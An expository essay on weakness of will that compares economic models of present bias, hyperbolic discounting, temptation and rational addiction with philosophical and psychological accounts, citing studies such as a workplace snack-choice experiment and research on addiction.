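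The same proofs apply to people who know that they are biased but misjudge by how much. Someone who overestimates her bias is still guaranteed not to do very badly, while someone who underestimates it can do as badly as a fully naive person. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly aware of their bias and partly naive about it, since they buy ways to commit themselves but also promise themselves every night that they will start a diet tomorrow. How well people foresee their own lapses has to be tested by experiment.

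### Ainslie: tonight as a precedent

In these models, a sophisticated person can act early or arrange a penalty for giving in, but once the temptation is in front of her, the weights determine what she does. Ainslie objects that people sometimes give a temptation their full attention and still refuse it. Holton explained this by willpower, a separate faculty. Ainslie tries to explain it by hyperbolic discounting alone.

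His explanation begins with adding choices together. Suppose the woman has a report to write every Tuesday and discounts hyperbolically with k = 3/7. Tonight's report, taken alone, is worth −0.4 to her. Seen from tonight, next Tuesday's is worth about 0.31 and the following one about 0.22. The three together are worth about 0.13, so if she had to decide once for all three weeks, she would write tonight. The total is positive because the temptation gets its advantage from being close, and only tonight's is close.

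There is some evidence that people and animals add rewards up in this way. Kirby and Guastello offered students smaller sooner and larger later sums of money on five occasions, several days apart. Many more students chose the larger sums when they chose for all five occasions at the start than when they chose each time, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats waited for the larger amount of sugar water more often when one choice settled the next three trials.

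But nobody makes the woman decide for three weeks at once. She can watch television tonight and plan to write every Tuesday from next week, as the naive woman does. Ainslie answers that she isn't sure what she will do next Tuesday, and her best evidence is what she does tonight. If she gives in, she will expect to give in again. She then has less reason to write next week, because the series of written reports that made it worthwhile no longer seems likely. If she writes, she can still expect to complete the series. Tonight's choice therefore affects all the later ones, and the value of the whole series can outweigh the appeal of one evening. Ainslie compares her successive selves to countries that avoid using a nuclear weapon for fear that nuclear war would become normal. No authority enforces the agreement, but each party can see what it would lose by breaking it. Scott-Kakures (2002),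 in *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book of the same name, describes the will in this theory as "neither a mysterious organ nor an idle cog".

Ainslie supports the idea with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing this one seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing also seems pointless, because one more cigarette would do her little harm. She has a reason to refuse only while her future is in doubt, so Ainslie concludes that this cigarette matters to her as a test case. The argument depends on each cigarette being nearly harmless. A report is worth writing whatever happens next week, so in that case the precedent can only add to a reason the woman already has.

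The theory also explains why some resolutions are easier to keep than others. A drinker tempted on New Year's Eve can tell herself that tonight is a special occasion and proves nothing about the rest of the year. She can then make the same excuse on her birthday and on Saturdays. If her rule is not to drink at all, she can't make an exception without noticing. Overeaters can't adopt such a clear rule, since they must eat something. Ainslie cites figures according to which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually give up for good, but only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep a large amount of weight off. The figures fit his account, but hunger and metabolism could also explain why diets fail.

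Fewer studies test self-prediction itself. Kirby and Guastello told a third group of students that the choice they made now was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students were free to choose differently each week, yet their patience fell between that of the other two groups. In a later experiment by Hofmeyr and colleagues, the same suggestion made smokers more patient. Ainslie's theory predicts both results, though students may also have taken the remark as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. The rat experiments rule out hints as the explanation of adding up, but they can't show that anyone treats a choice as a precedent.

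On Ainslie's account, a person can resist temptation only if her forecast of her own behaviour is uncertain enough for her conduct to change it. The naive woman, who is certain that she will behave next week, therefore has nothing at stake tonight, and neither does a woman who is certain that she will fail.

Ainslie uses all this against the β-δ rule, but his argument depends on δ. With β at 0.7 and δ at 1, next Tuesday's report is worth 1.4 to her tonight. Two reports are then enough to make her write, and adding up helps even more under the β-δ rule than under the hyperbola. Ainslie replies that a δ close to 1 is the patience of a banker, which nobody is born with and which needs explaining. If δ is instead 0.794 a day, a steep rate that he uses for illustration, and β is set so that tomorrow still has a weight of 0.7, all the later Tuesdays together are worth less than 0.08, too little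 to outweigh tonight's −0.4.

### Temptation without a change of preference

Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) offers an alternative in which a person wants to limit her own options even though her preferences never change. In their example, someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger but knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. She would rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both, even if she would order the vegetarian dish at either, because resisting a hamburger on the menu is unpleasant.

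The model gives each option two values. Its commitment value u is what the option is worth when there is nothing else to choose, and its temptation value v measures its pull. When she faces a set of options A, she chooses the one with the highest u + v, and the set as a whole is worth

U(A) = max (u + v) − max v

where each maximum is taken over the options in A. The cost of self-control is the difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one she chooses.

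Suppose that writing the report has a u of 2 and a v of 0, while television has a u of 0 and a v of 1.5. An evening with only the report is worth 2, and an evening with only television is worth 0. With both available, u + v is 2 for writing and 1.5 for television, so she writes, but the evening is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. On Monday, she would give up to 1.5 units to get the television out of the house. If television's v were 2.4, she would watch it, and the evening would be worth 0, the same as an evening with only television.

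Under the β-δ rule, a sophisticated woman would pay to remove the television only if she expected to watch it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she would also pay to remove a temptation she would resist. Observers can't tell the theories apart just by watching people yield. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) show in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that, if temptation is strong enough, their model can reproduce β-δ behaviour in any decision problem with finitely many options and no uncertainty.

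The models also differ over whether yielding is a mistake. Strotz compared a person over time to brothers who take turns running a family estate, and he thought the question of what such a person really wants had no clear meaning. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge the woman's choices from an earlier point, when all the outcomes are still in the future and β drops out. Gul and Pesendorfer don't have to choose between selves, because in their model she has the same preferences on both days and is better off without the temptation. They admit that economists, who usually infer people's interests from their choices, find it hard to say what acting against one's interest could mean. They therefore look at choices people make before the temptation arrives. When the woman watches television, she takes the option she would have rejected on Monday, and u still ranks it below writing. That resembles Mele's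 account, in which a desire can be stronger than the person's evaluation of its object warrants. But u records a choice made in advance, and the model doesn't specify whether she still thinks on Tuesday evening that writing is better.

The model assumes that only the most tempting option in a set affects her. So if one set of options is at least as good as another, the two combined must rank between them, a condition called set betweenness. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, an evening with both a television and a telephone in the room may be harder to get through than an evening with either alone, which is inconsistent with set betweenness. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate, and say they left such cases out to stay close to the standard theory.

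### Does β explain anything?

Saying that the woman left the report because her β is 0.7 may seem only to restate the question in symbols. Ainslie complains that the extra weight on the present has no clear basis.

The formula can be tested, because a value of β fitted to one choice has consequences for others. The model predicts that a woman with a β of 0.7 who leaves this report unwritten will write one that brings more than 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 units. It also predicts that on Monday she will agree to any report that brings more than 6 and, if she is sophisticated, will accept a penalty that makes her keep the agreement. If she does none of these things, the model is wrong about her. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend it on these grounds as a useful and disciplined improvement on constant-rate discounting, without claiming that it is strictly correct.

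The objection is right about causes. As Gabaix and Laibson showed, a person who sees every future event through the same amount of noise also acts as if her β were 0.7. Economists who study present bias have not agreed on what β means either. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that George Akerlof used essentially the same preferences in a 1991 paper on procrastination, but described the extra weight as an illusion that makes today's costs seem larger than they are in the person's true preferences. Socrates could have accepted that description. We need evidence from outside the formula to decide whether β reflects a real weight on the present or an illusion.

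George Loewenstein proposed that appetite and emotion make people impatient when a reward is at hand. Brain scans by McClure and colleagues gave this some support, because certain regions responded only to imminent rewards. Ainslie finds the explanation too narrow, since people put off reports without any strong appetite or emotion. Some impulses, such as buying a house against one's better judgement, last far longer than any arousal could, and people often talk themselves into an exception before the craving starts. He prefers to treat the hyperbola as a basic feature of how animals respond to reward, and cites signs of it in infants. This gives the extra weight a broader basis than β has, but doesn't explain why the curve has that shape. Dasgupta and Maskin's evolutionary account is one attempt to do that.

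O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against seeing present bias everywhere. Some shoppers keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper by weight. A sophisticated shopper might do this to stop herself eating too much at home. But a shopper who has just had lunch might also do it week after week because she expects not to be hungry later. This is projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present state more than they will. Both shoppers buy small packets, but the second does so because of a forecasting error.

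## Views that there is no single fault to explain

O'Donoghue and Rabin advise against seeing present bias everywhere, which leaves open whether a lapse always involves a fault. A smoker who says he wants to quit and then lights another cigarette may simply prefer smoking. Other writers think something has gone wrong but doubt that it is the same thing each time. Some philosophers think the mistake can be in the judgement the person acts against.

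### People do what they want

Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational, by which they meant that the addict follows a consistent plan and takes account of the future. The addict in their model forecasts the harm correctly and discounts it at a constant rate. Although he seems to act against his better judgement, he therefore has neither of the faults that the forecasting and present-bias accounts describe.

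In their model, past consumption builds up a stock that slowly wears off. With a harmful habit, a larger stock damages health and earnings and makes any given amount less satisfying, but it also increases the value of having a little more now. The full price of a cigarette is therefore its price in the shop plus the later harm it will do. A person is potentially addicted if consuming more today leads him to consume more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

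(r + 2d) × a > b

where r is the rate at which he discounts the future, d is the rate at which the stock wears off, a measures how much the stock adds to the value of the next cigarette, and b measures how steeply the harm mounts as the stock grows. Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and d is 0.1. For a patient man with r at 0.05, the left side is 0.5, and he forms no habit. For an impatient man with r at 0.5, it is 1.4, and he can become addicted. Neither of them breaks a plan.

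When past consumption has a strong effect, someone whose accumulated consumption is below a threshold drifts towards giving up, while someone above it smokes more and more until he settles at a high level. A bad year can therefore leave a lasting habit. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took drugs under the stress of Vietnam, most of whom stopped when they came home, though many did not. Strong addictions also have to end abruptly, because today's cigarette is worth much more to someone who will keep smoking than to someone who is about to quit. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think such a smoker will stop when he finds a method that makes the long-term gain sufficiently larger than the short-term pain.

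The model allows any degree of impatience, so it can fit almost any one smoker's history. Its main testable prediction is that a smoker who looks ahead will cut down when he learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now would leave him wanting more of them then. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this prediction was very fragile. It also found that consumption did fall in American states after they passed a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

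The tax result counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but not against present bias. A smoker with β at 0.7 still gives next year's price 70 per cent of its ordinary weight, so she has a weaker version of the same reason to cut down. Becker and Murphy also cite the effect of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, which by one estimate had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent eleven years later. They conclude that most smokers care about distant harm. The fall also suggests that many people had underestimated the harm before the report, which fits the forecasting view.

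People who pay to restrict themselves are a bigger problem for the model. A person with a consistent plan gains nothing by penalising an option, since he will take it only if he wants it. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the example of someone who joins a savings plan that penalises him if he fails to keep it up. Becker and Murphy can explain why smokers go to clinics or chew gum, because these may make stopping less painful. They also expect a rational smoker to try several methods that fail. But their explanation doesn't cover a self-imposed fine for smoking, which doesn't make stopping less painful. Gul and Pesendorfer can explain the fine without supposing that preferences change, but only by assuming that resisting temptation itself makes a person worse off, which Becker and Murphy's model leaves out.

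A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about improving one's reasoning, defended a blunter version of the view using what the economist Bryan Caplan calls the Gun-to-the-Head Test. By this test, if a threat would make an alcoholic stop drinking, he could have stopped all along, whereas no threat will stop the hands of someone with Parkinson's disease from shaking. The commenter concluded that people smoke and procrastinate because they enjoy it, and that they claim weakness because others judge a helpless addict less harshly than someone who says he likes smoking and it is nobody else's business.

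The test can show that a drinker is not under compulsion, but akrasia is free action by definition, so the drinker may still be akratic. Another member imagined holding the gun to a smoker and a jogger for much longer. The smoker would suffer, lose the urge, eventually thank the gunman and not go back to smoking even in private. The jogger would stay resentful and start jogging again. The first commenter replied that many people relapse long after withdrawal, which suggests that they were seeking pleasure more than avoiding pain. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how often each description fits.

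Evidence could settle part of this dispute. If talk of weakness is an excuse, people should have no use for it when nobody is listening, so a smoker who struggles in secret is evidence against the theory. But the same commenter also held that if you don't do something and nothing outside you prevents it, you didn't want to do it. No behaviour could count against that claim, because it infers what people want from what they do. Hare's denial of akrasia avoids counterexamples in much the same way.

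### One word for several problems

*There is No Akrasia*, a LessWrong post by lifelonglearner published no later than May 2017, makes the more practical argument that treating akrasia as a single thing does harm, and that people would do better to drop the word and describe their particular problem. Despite its title, the post does not argue that akrasia does not exist.

The post compares asking how to "solve akrasia" with asking how to solve cognitive bias. An exercise that makes people less overconfident will not help them with a different bias, such as neglecting the scale of a problem. Likewise, someone who forgets tasks needs a system of lists, while someone who favours short-term gains might commit himself in advance. Someone with little motivation should ask why he cares about the goal, and may find that he doesn't. The author would browse the internet and regret it at the end of the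 day. This came partly from not having planned anything else, for which the author proposed a schedule, and partly from preferring novelty at the time, for which the author proposed a short break to meditate. The author also thought the word "akrasia" discouraged people, who might try less hard once they believed they had it. A commenter called it "not-doing-the-thing syndrome", joking that the diagnosis only restates the problem.

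The evidence for this is the author's own experience and a few conversations. Critics replied that the cases may share a cause. One suggested that a part of the mind pursues goals the person isn't aware of and learns to evade each new technique, which would explain why most remedies soon stop working. Another suggested that we evolved to resist plans that take a lot of energy and bring little benefit, and that the failures are different ways of resisting. A third pointed out that treating depression as one condition can work better than treating its symptoms separately.

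These suggestions lead to different predictions. If the problems are separate, a to-do list should help people who forget and do little for people who are tempted. If they have one cause, a person who solves one problem should soon develop another. Nobody in the discussion had tested either prediction. The list of problems also bears less on strict akrasia than it seems to, because a woman who forgets her report is not acting against a judgement she has in mind. A to-do list can prevent forgetting, but that doesn't explain why someone who remembers the report still doesn't write it.

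Aversion is harder to separate from the other accounts. In the comments on an earlier LessWrong post, a member who taught motivational techniques argued that people who put off writing usually do so because thinking about an unfinished task makes them feel bad, not because they are avoiding the effort. They mistake this feeling for a dislike of writing, and it goes away once they start because they stop thinking about the task being unfinished. If that is right, part of the 6 units of effort that the woman expects from her report is a forecasting error. With a β of 0.7, she would still write the report if she expected less than 5.6 units.

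### The forum's argument about discounting

That earlier post, *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* (2009), introduced many members to Ainslie's theory that hyperbolic discounting puts a person's successive selves in conflict. It compares the change of preference to being forced to take a pill that will make you want to kill people. If you knew this would happen next month, you would try to get yourself locked up first, and an alcoholic who moves to a town where no one sells alcohol is doing something similar.

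The post defined akrasia as acting against one's long-term interests. A commenter objected that it means acting against one's better judgement. Someone who wholeheartedly approves of favouring the present is imprudent but not akratic, while failing to do what one thinks morally right can be akratic even when it isn't imprudent. The post's author conceded that Ainslie had adapted the word to his own purposes, and asked for a better one.

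The July 2012 post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* questioned the theory itself. It argued that people whose preferences reverse predictably should be easy to exploit, since they would pay to switch to the later reward and then pay to switch back, yet few businesses seem to make money this way. It also quoted a January 2011 paper by Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström, who gave 413 Danish adults choices between sums of money at different dates. They estimated a constant discount rate of 5.6 per cent a year and could not distinguish β from 1, the value that indicates no present bias. They also found no present bias among students in Copenhagen.

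The low rate depends on a correction for the lower value people may place on each extra dollar. Suppose a woman chooses $100 now over $110 in a year. If the extra $10 is worth less to her than a tenth of the first $100, waiting would have made her less than 10 per cent better off, so her choice shows less impatience than it seems to. Without this correction, the Danish estimate would have been 18.3 per cent.

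Members replied that payday lenders do profit from impatience, but that competition and regulation limit how much anyone can make from it. In *Prepared to wait*, a 2012 discussion of a similar study, a commenter suggested that money may be too abstract a reward to trigger hyperbolic discounting. This is a fair objection to the Danish result, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless its defenders say in advance which rewards count. In *Time and effort discounting*, from 2011, a member thought people were more likely to use rough rules suited to an uncertain world than to have a hyperbolic discount function. When reminded that rats and pigeons also discount hyperbolically, the member wondered whether natural selection had made the function a default, much as Dasgupta and Maskin would suggest.

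Another member blamed akrasia on a failure to predict oneself rather than on discounting. On this view, predicting an action and deciding on it would be the same for an agent who models her own thinking perfectly, so she could never expect to do one thing and then do another. But the post's own illustration counts against this. A person who believes she is competent works at improving and becomes competent, while a person who believes she is not gives up and stays as she is. Both predict themselves correctly, but the second does worse. A commenter replied that someone can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated woman, for example, knows she will go to the film but would have planned otherwise.

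### When the better judgement is the mistake

All these accounts assume that the person would have done better to follow her judgement. Suppose the woman with the report believes that writing it will bring 8 units, when it will really bring 5. If she watches television while still thinking that she ought to write, she is akratic but has chosen the better option.

Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that an akratic person may be doing what she has most reason to do without believing so. Her main example was Huckleberry Finn, a case Jonathan Bennett had brought into philosophy in 1974. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Huck thinks he ought to turn Jim in because Jim is Miss Watson's property. His judgement ignores his friendship with Jim and much else that matters, though his conduct takes them into account. He has made no mistake about what will happen, so better forecasting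 would not correct his error. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, asks whether philosophers have drawn the right lesson from the episode.

Nomy Arpaly's example, from 2000, does involve a forecast. Emily has always thought it best to take a PhD in chemistry. As the course goes on she grows restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses these feelings and decides to carry on. Her talents don't suit the subject, and the students who thrive there are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, while still thinking that she ought to stay. Her considered judgement rests on the worse forecast, and her feelings reflect what it missed. This is the opposite of Socrates' view that appearances mislead people and careful measurement saves them. Arpaly concludes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief", and that Emily acts rationally because quitting fits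 most of her other beliefs and desires. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly adds that following one's judgement can be seriously irrational when acting against it would be only trivially so.

Arpaly's claim is about how we should assess people after they act, and it gives Emily no help while she is deciding. Arpaly does not recommend defying one's best judgement. *Acting rationally* (2019), a reader's notes on her article, explains why such advice would be useless. If I decided that I had better ignore my best judgement and go to the cinema, going to the cinema would have become my best judgement.

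Defenders of the traditional view answer that Emily's reasoning is faulty because she concluded that her reasons favoured staying and then did not act on that conclusion. On their view, this is a defect even if the conclusion was wrong and things turn out well. Joshi (2017) proposes a compromise in which akratic people are always irrational, but people like Huck are irrational in what they believe, not in what they do.

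McIntyre later gave more weight to this kind of defect, and Stroud and Svirsky read her as criticising her own earlier neglect of it. In 2006 she accepted Holton's view that weakness of will means abandoning a resolution, and said that it always involves a failed attempt to manage oneself. But she denied that such a failure always makes a person irrational. She also pointed out that if akrasia were the gravest fault, a person who had broken a resolution could escape the charge by persuading herself that the resolution had been a bad one. McIntyre thought it usually better to break the resolution and admit that one should have kept it.

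No experiment can decide whether rationality requires people to follow their own conclusions, since that is a question about standards. But Arpaly's description of Emily depends on Emily's feelings being a response to her real situation. If most doctoral students feel restless and sad for a time, including those who go on to do well, then Emily's feelings were weak evidence about whether to stay, and she was lucky to be right. Studies that follow such students could show how well these feelings predict who would be better off leaving. The woman who watches television raises the same issue. If her last three reports went unread, her reluctance may reflect something she overlooked in her judgement, but if she feels the same reluctance before every task, it doesn't indicate which reports are worth writing.

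## Does the better judgement survive the moment of temptation?

Socrates thought that a person who gives in to temptation no longer believes, at that moment, that the other course is better. Davidson thought she can still judge it better, all things considered, while acting against it. Present bias does not settle which of them is right. The woman with the unwritten report gives tomorrow a weight of 0.7. That weight may be part of her judgement about what is best, in which case she is inconsistent over time but not akratic. Or it may describe only how strongly the television attracts her, in which case she may be acting against her judgement.

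Standard economic theory can't represent the second case. In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a roundtable of philosophers and psychologists, Nora Heinzelmann points out that the theory treats what a person prefers, values and chooses as the same thing. Suppose a diner orders dessert while telling her friends that she would prefer a good night's sleep. The theory implies that either the order or the remark is not genuine. So when economists report that someone's preference reversed, they mean that her choice changed, and we need other evidence to tell whether her judgement did too.

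### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The researchers asked each person to choose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts for delivery a week later, at a stated time of day. When they returned, they asked what each person wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. They scheduled each visit either just after lunch, when most people would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Each of the four combinations had 50 people.

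They expected people to switch from fruit to less healthy snacks, and used the β-δ model to explain why. Suppose an apple is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, while a chocolate bar is worth 100 at each time. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, someone choosing a snack to eat immediately values the apple at 25 + 100 = 125 and the bar at 100 + 50 = 150. One period earlier, all the benefits are still in the future, so β halves them all, and the apple is worth 112.5 and the bar 100.

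| When choosing in advance | When the snack came | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Of those who chose fruit, switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 13 of 50 | 62% |
| Hungry | Full | 22 of 50 | 69% |
| Full | Hungry | 27 of 50 | 82% |
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 | 82% |

The advance choices contain a forecasting error. People who were hungry when they chose were more likely to ask for an unhealthy snack, whether they would be hungry or full when it came. Participants did allow for their future appetite, but their current appetite should have made no difference.

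Kramer, Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar error with no temptation involved. They gave 104 children and adults pretzels to make them thirsty, then asked which they would want the next day, pretzels or water. About 70 per cent said water and gave their current thirst as the reason. Adults who had not yet eaten pretzels did not expect to want water.

People who were full on both occasions could have predicted their appetite from how they already felt, but 62 per cent of those who had asked for fruit switched to something else. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is, because they are feeling it, but they ask their future selves for self-control that they won't exercise now. Some workers may also have asked for fruit to look sensible to a stranger. Across the four groups, about 70 of the 99 people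 who chose fruit switched, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a later Dutch study with similar snacks, in which only 27 per cent of those who intended to eat fruit switched, so the size of the effect varies a good deal.

The experiment therefore shows a wrong forecast in the advance choices and a changed preference a week later. Read and van Leeuwen never asked anyone which snack was better overall, so it doesn't show that anyone's judgement changed. A man who takes a chocolate bar at half past four may think it's the right snack for a tiring day, or that he should have the apple. One suggestive result is that women chose no more unhealthy snacks than men in advance, but more at the second visit. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted this from earlier research, in which women were more likely than men to think of sweet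 foods as pleasant but unhealthy. If the women in Amsterdam shared that attitude, the group with more reservations about chocolate was also more likely to switch to it. We can't tell whether they still had those reservations when they took it.

Read and van Leeuwen built on George Loewenstein's work on "visceral factors", which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, strong emotion and drug craving. Loewenstein thinks that people in a calm state underestimate how strongly such a factor will move them. In one of his experiments with colleagues, people could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already become curious. But in *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) also wrote that people who do what is bad for them often know it at the time and feel "out of control".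 On his account, a bad forecast can lead someone into temptation, but giving in doesn't require a mistaken belief. The experiments support his claim about forecasts, while his claim about what people know at the time rests on their own descriptions of the experience.

### Children who came to value the prize less

In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton argues that people who give in to temptation have usually changed their minds about what is best. His earlier essay *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* had allowed that a desire may overwhelm a person's judgement, corrupt it, or move her before she makes one. In the book he says that ordinary temptation usually corrupts judgement, capturing a person's attention and narrowing her view until she thinks giving in is best. When she gives in, she therefore breaks her resolution but is not akratic.

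His main evidence is Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller's *Why not wait* (1983), which reports three studies with 158 third graders, aged about eight or nine.

Each child could have a less preferred reward at once or wait for a preferred one. After ten minutes with the preferred reward in view, the children valued it less than they had at first. In the second study, this drop occurred only when the two rewards were very close in value at first. In the third, children waited least under the conditions that had produced the biggest drop. Karniol and Miller concluded that people stop waiting because they have come to value the outcome differently.

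May, in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, objects that the children came to value the preferred treat less but didn't reverse their ranking. A child who lowers her rating of it from 10 to 9.5 still prefers it to a treat she rates at 9. Holton says the shift is typically complete by the time people give in, and May replies that the findings don't show this. The third study also compares conditions, so it doesn't show that the individual children who gave up had come to prefer the other treat. And the children may have been partly right to lower their valuation, since after ten minutes they knew how dull waiting was.

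The finding about these children is also limited to rewards of similar value. Holton notes that when people think the reward for holding out is much larger, dwelling on it seems to strengthen their resolve. So a smoker who weighs a cigarette against years of life is unlike the children, unless he counts only the harm from this one cigarette, which makes the two values much closer.

Holton explains the shift by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. The tempted person realises that she is about to give in and changes her judgement to match. Ferrero (2012), in another review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, points out that this explanation is Holton's own, not Karniol and Miller's. He asks why she expects to give in at all, and why she doesn't drop that expectation instead of her judgement. He suggests that attention alone could change her verdict. If attention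 makes the treat look better and she then takes it, her misjudgement causes the lapse, as Socrates thought. If she changes her verdict because she already expects to give in, something else was already moving her to do so, and the new verdict is closer to an excuse.

### Levy on addiction

Holton makes an exception for addiction. He thinks an addict's judgement does not change, but the desire stops matching it. He relies on research by Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge, who found that addicted animals can go on wanting something out of proportion to how much they like it. The researchers judged liking from signs such as licking. Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, argues nearly the opposite.

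To take a drug, an addict may have to find money, contact a dealer, drive to meet him and then find somewhere private. The philosopher Levy finds it implausible that an irresistible desire could drive such a long and careful series of actions. Addicts also respond to ordinary incentives, and most eventually quit. All this suggests that they think taking the drug is the best thing to do. But they also put time and energy into avoiding drugs, which suggests that they think they should abstain. Levy concludes that they alternate between the two judgements.

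He proposes a mechanism based on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the cells responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the cells responded to the signal instead, and if no juice followed, their activity dropped below normal. The cells seem to register the difference between what the animal expected and what it got. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain registers the drug as better than expected every time and never learns its true value.

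Levy combines this with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce its errors, either by acting on the world or by revising its picture of the world. For an addict, a sign that drugs are available produces a large error. She can remove it by returning to an old picture, from the days when she took the drug for pleasure and thought it worth taking, and so she judges that she should take the drug. After she has taken it, or has been away from such signs for long enough, that picture no longer fits, and she again thinks she should abstain. Levy compares this to Capgras delusion, in which a person looks at his wife, lacks the usual feeling of familiarity, and comes to believe that an impostor has replaced her.

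Unlike Ainslie, Levy thinks a drug cue alone can change an addict's judgement before the drug is within reach. Like Becker and Murphy, he cites the soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam, but he thinks most of them stopped after returning home because they rarely met those cues there. But we would expect the same result if the cues only caused cravings and didn't change anyone's judgement.

Levy's evidence about ordinary temptation is more specific. It comes from experiments on "ego depletion", the idea that people can use up their self-control. Participants who had just exercised self-control chose more tempting goods, even for delivery days later. A craving might compel someone to grab what is in front of her, but it is hard to see how it could compel her to order something for next week against her judgement. Other depleted participants found weak arguments more convincing. These results would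 be good evidence for judgement shift if the effect were reliable, but in the Brains Blog roundtable Levy says he is no longer confident about depletion, because crucial experiments failed to replicate.

In *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?*, Levy calls the mechanism "highly speculative" and says that courts should not yet rely on it. He also accepts that the brain can reduce an error by prompting action, and that this requires only a representation that may be too fragmentary to count as a belief. This leaves a gap in his account, because an addict's brain could then lead her to seek the drug without changing her judgement. Berridge thinks that dopamine makes people want things and is not needed for learning, since mice without it seem to learn normally. Levy argues that his own account is compatible with this, but Holton used Berridge's work to support the view that the judgement doesn't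 change. The dopamine findings therefore don't show whether Levy or Holton is right.

### How an unchanged verdict could lose

Some experiences suggest that people keep their better judgement while acting against it. While he is drinking, Sam says it would be best to abstain, and many people feel regret before they have finished the cake. Such quick regret fits poorly with Levy's account, because he thinks each of an addict's two verdicts can last for hours. But regret doesn't prove that the better judgement survived. A woman who sells a house she loves may regret it as she signs, while still thinking the sale is best.

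*Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* makes a related objection to Levy.

 

That article notes that many addicts say they know what they do is wrong. Levy replies that people can be mistaken about their own states of mind, which the article rejects. A simpler answer is that an addict may know that taking heroin is illegal and harmful and still think it the best thing to do tonight.

In the Brains Blog roundtable, the philosopher Julia Haas explains how people could act against a judgement they still hold. She describes three brain systems that can each select an action. A hardwired system approaches attractive things and avoids unpleasant ones, a habitual system repeats what has worked before, and a deliberative system compares possible outcomes. Haas argues that the brain gives control to the system whose estimate is likely to be most accurate in a given kind of situation, regardless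 of which action that system values most. A person can therefore rate one option higher through deliberation and take another out of habit.

In an example of Davidson's, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He thinks it would be better to stay where he is and sleep, but he gets up and brushes them. On Haas's account, the habitual system has taken control because brushing is usually worthwhile. Experiments with rats support the idea that habit can work this way. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then made the reward unpleasant by pairing it with something noxious. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, while rats with long training carried on.

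Haas uses the other systems to explain other lapses. When Austin considers his ice cream, its appeal makes the hardwired system remove the alternative from his deliberation, so he takes it calmly because nothing else is left to choose. Her 2018 paper, *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will*, also discusses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Many who continued sweated heavily or laughed at odd moments, and some had seizures. When two experimenters disagreed in front of them about whether to go on, 19 out of 20 stopped there. They clearly did not want to continue for its own sake, though some may have judged it best to obey until the authorities disagreed.

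Some of these cases support retained judgement better than others. The tooth-brushing case supports it best, provided that a person's judgement comes from the deliberative system, as Haas assumes. But she expects the man to stop after a few bad nights, as the habitual system learns, so this kind of habit can't explain someone who has regretted pressing the snooze button for ten years. Austin's case is weaker because, if his brain has removed the alternative from consideration, it isn't obvious that he still judges it better. Haas replies that he may be aware of an option his decision system has dropped.

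Agnes Moors, a psychologist at the same roundtable, doubts that habit explains much human weakness. She cites five recent attempts to produce habits in people in the lab, all of which failed. In her view, the conflict is between two goals, and the person pursues the one she expects to serve better. A smoker may value health more than pleasure but think that this cigarette is much more likely to bring pleasure than refusing it is to prevent illness. Moors allows that such expectations can be wrong, in which case her explanation is a version of the forecasting view. If they are right, the smoker may be making a sensible choice each time, even though the choices add up to a bad result.

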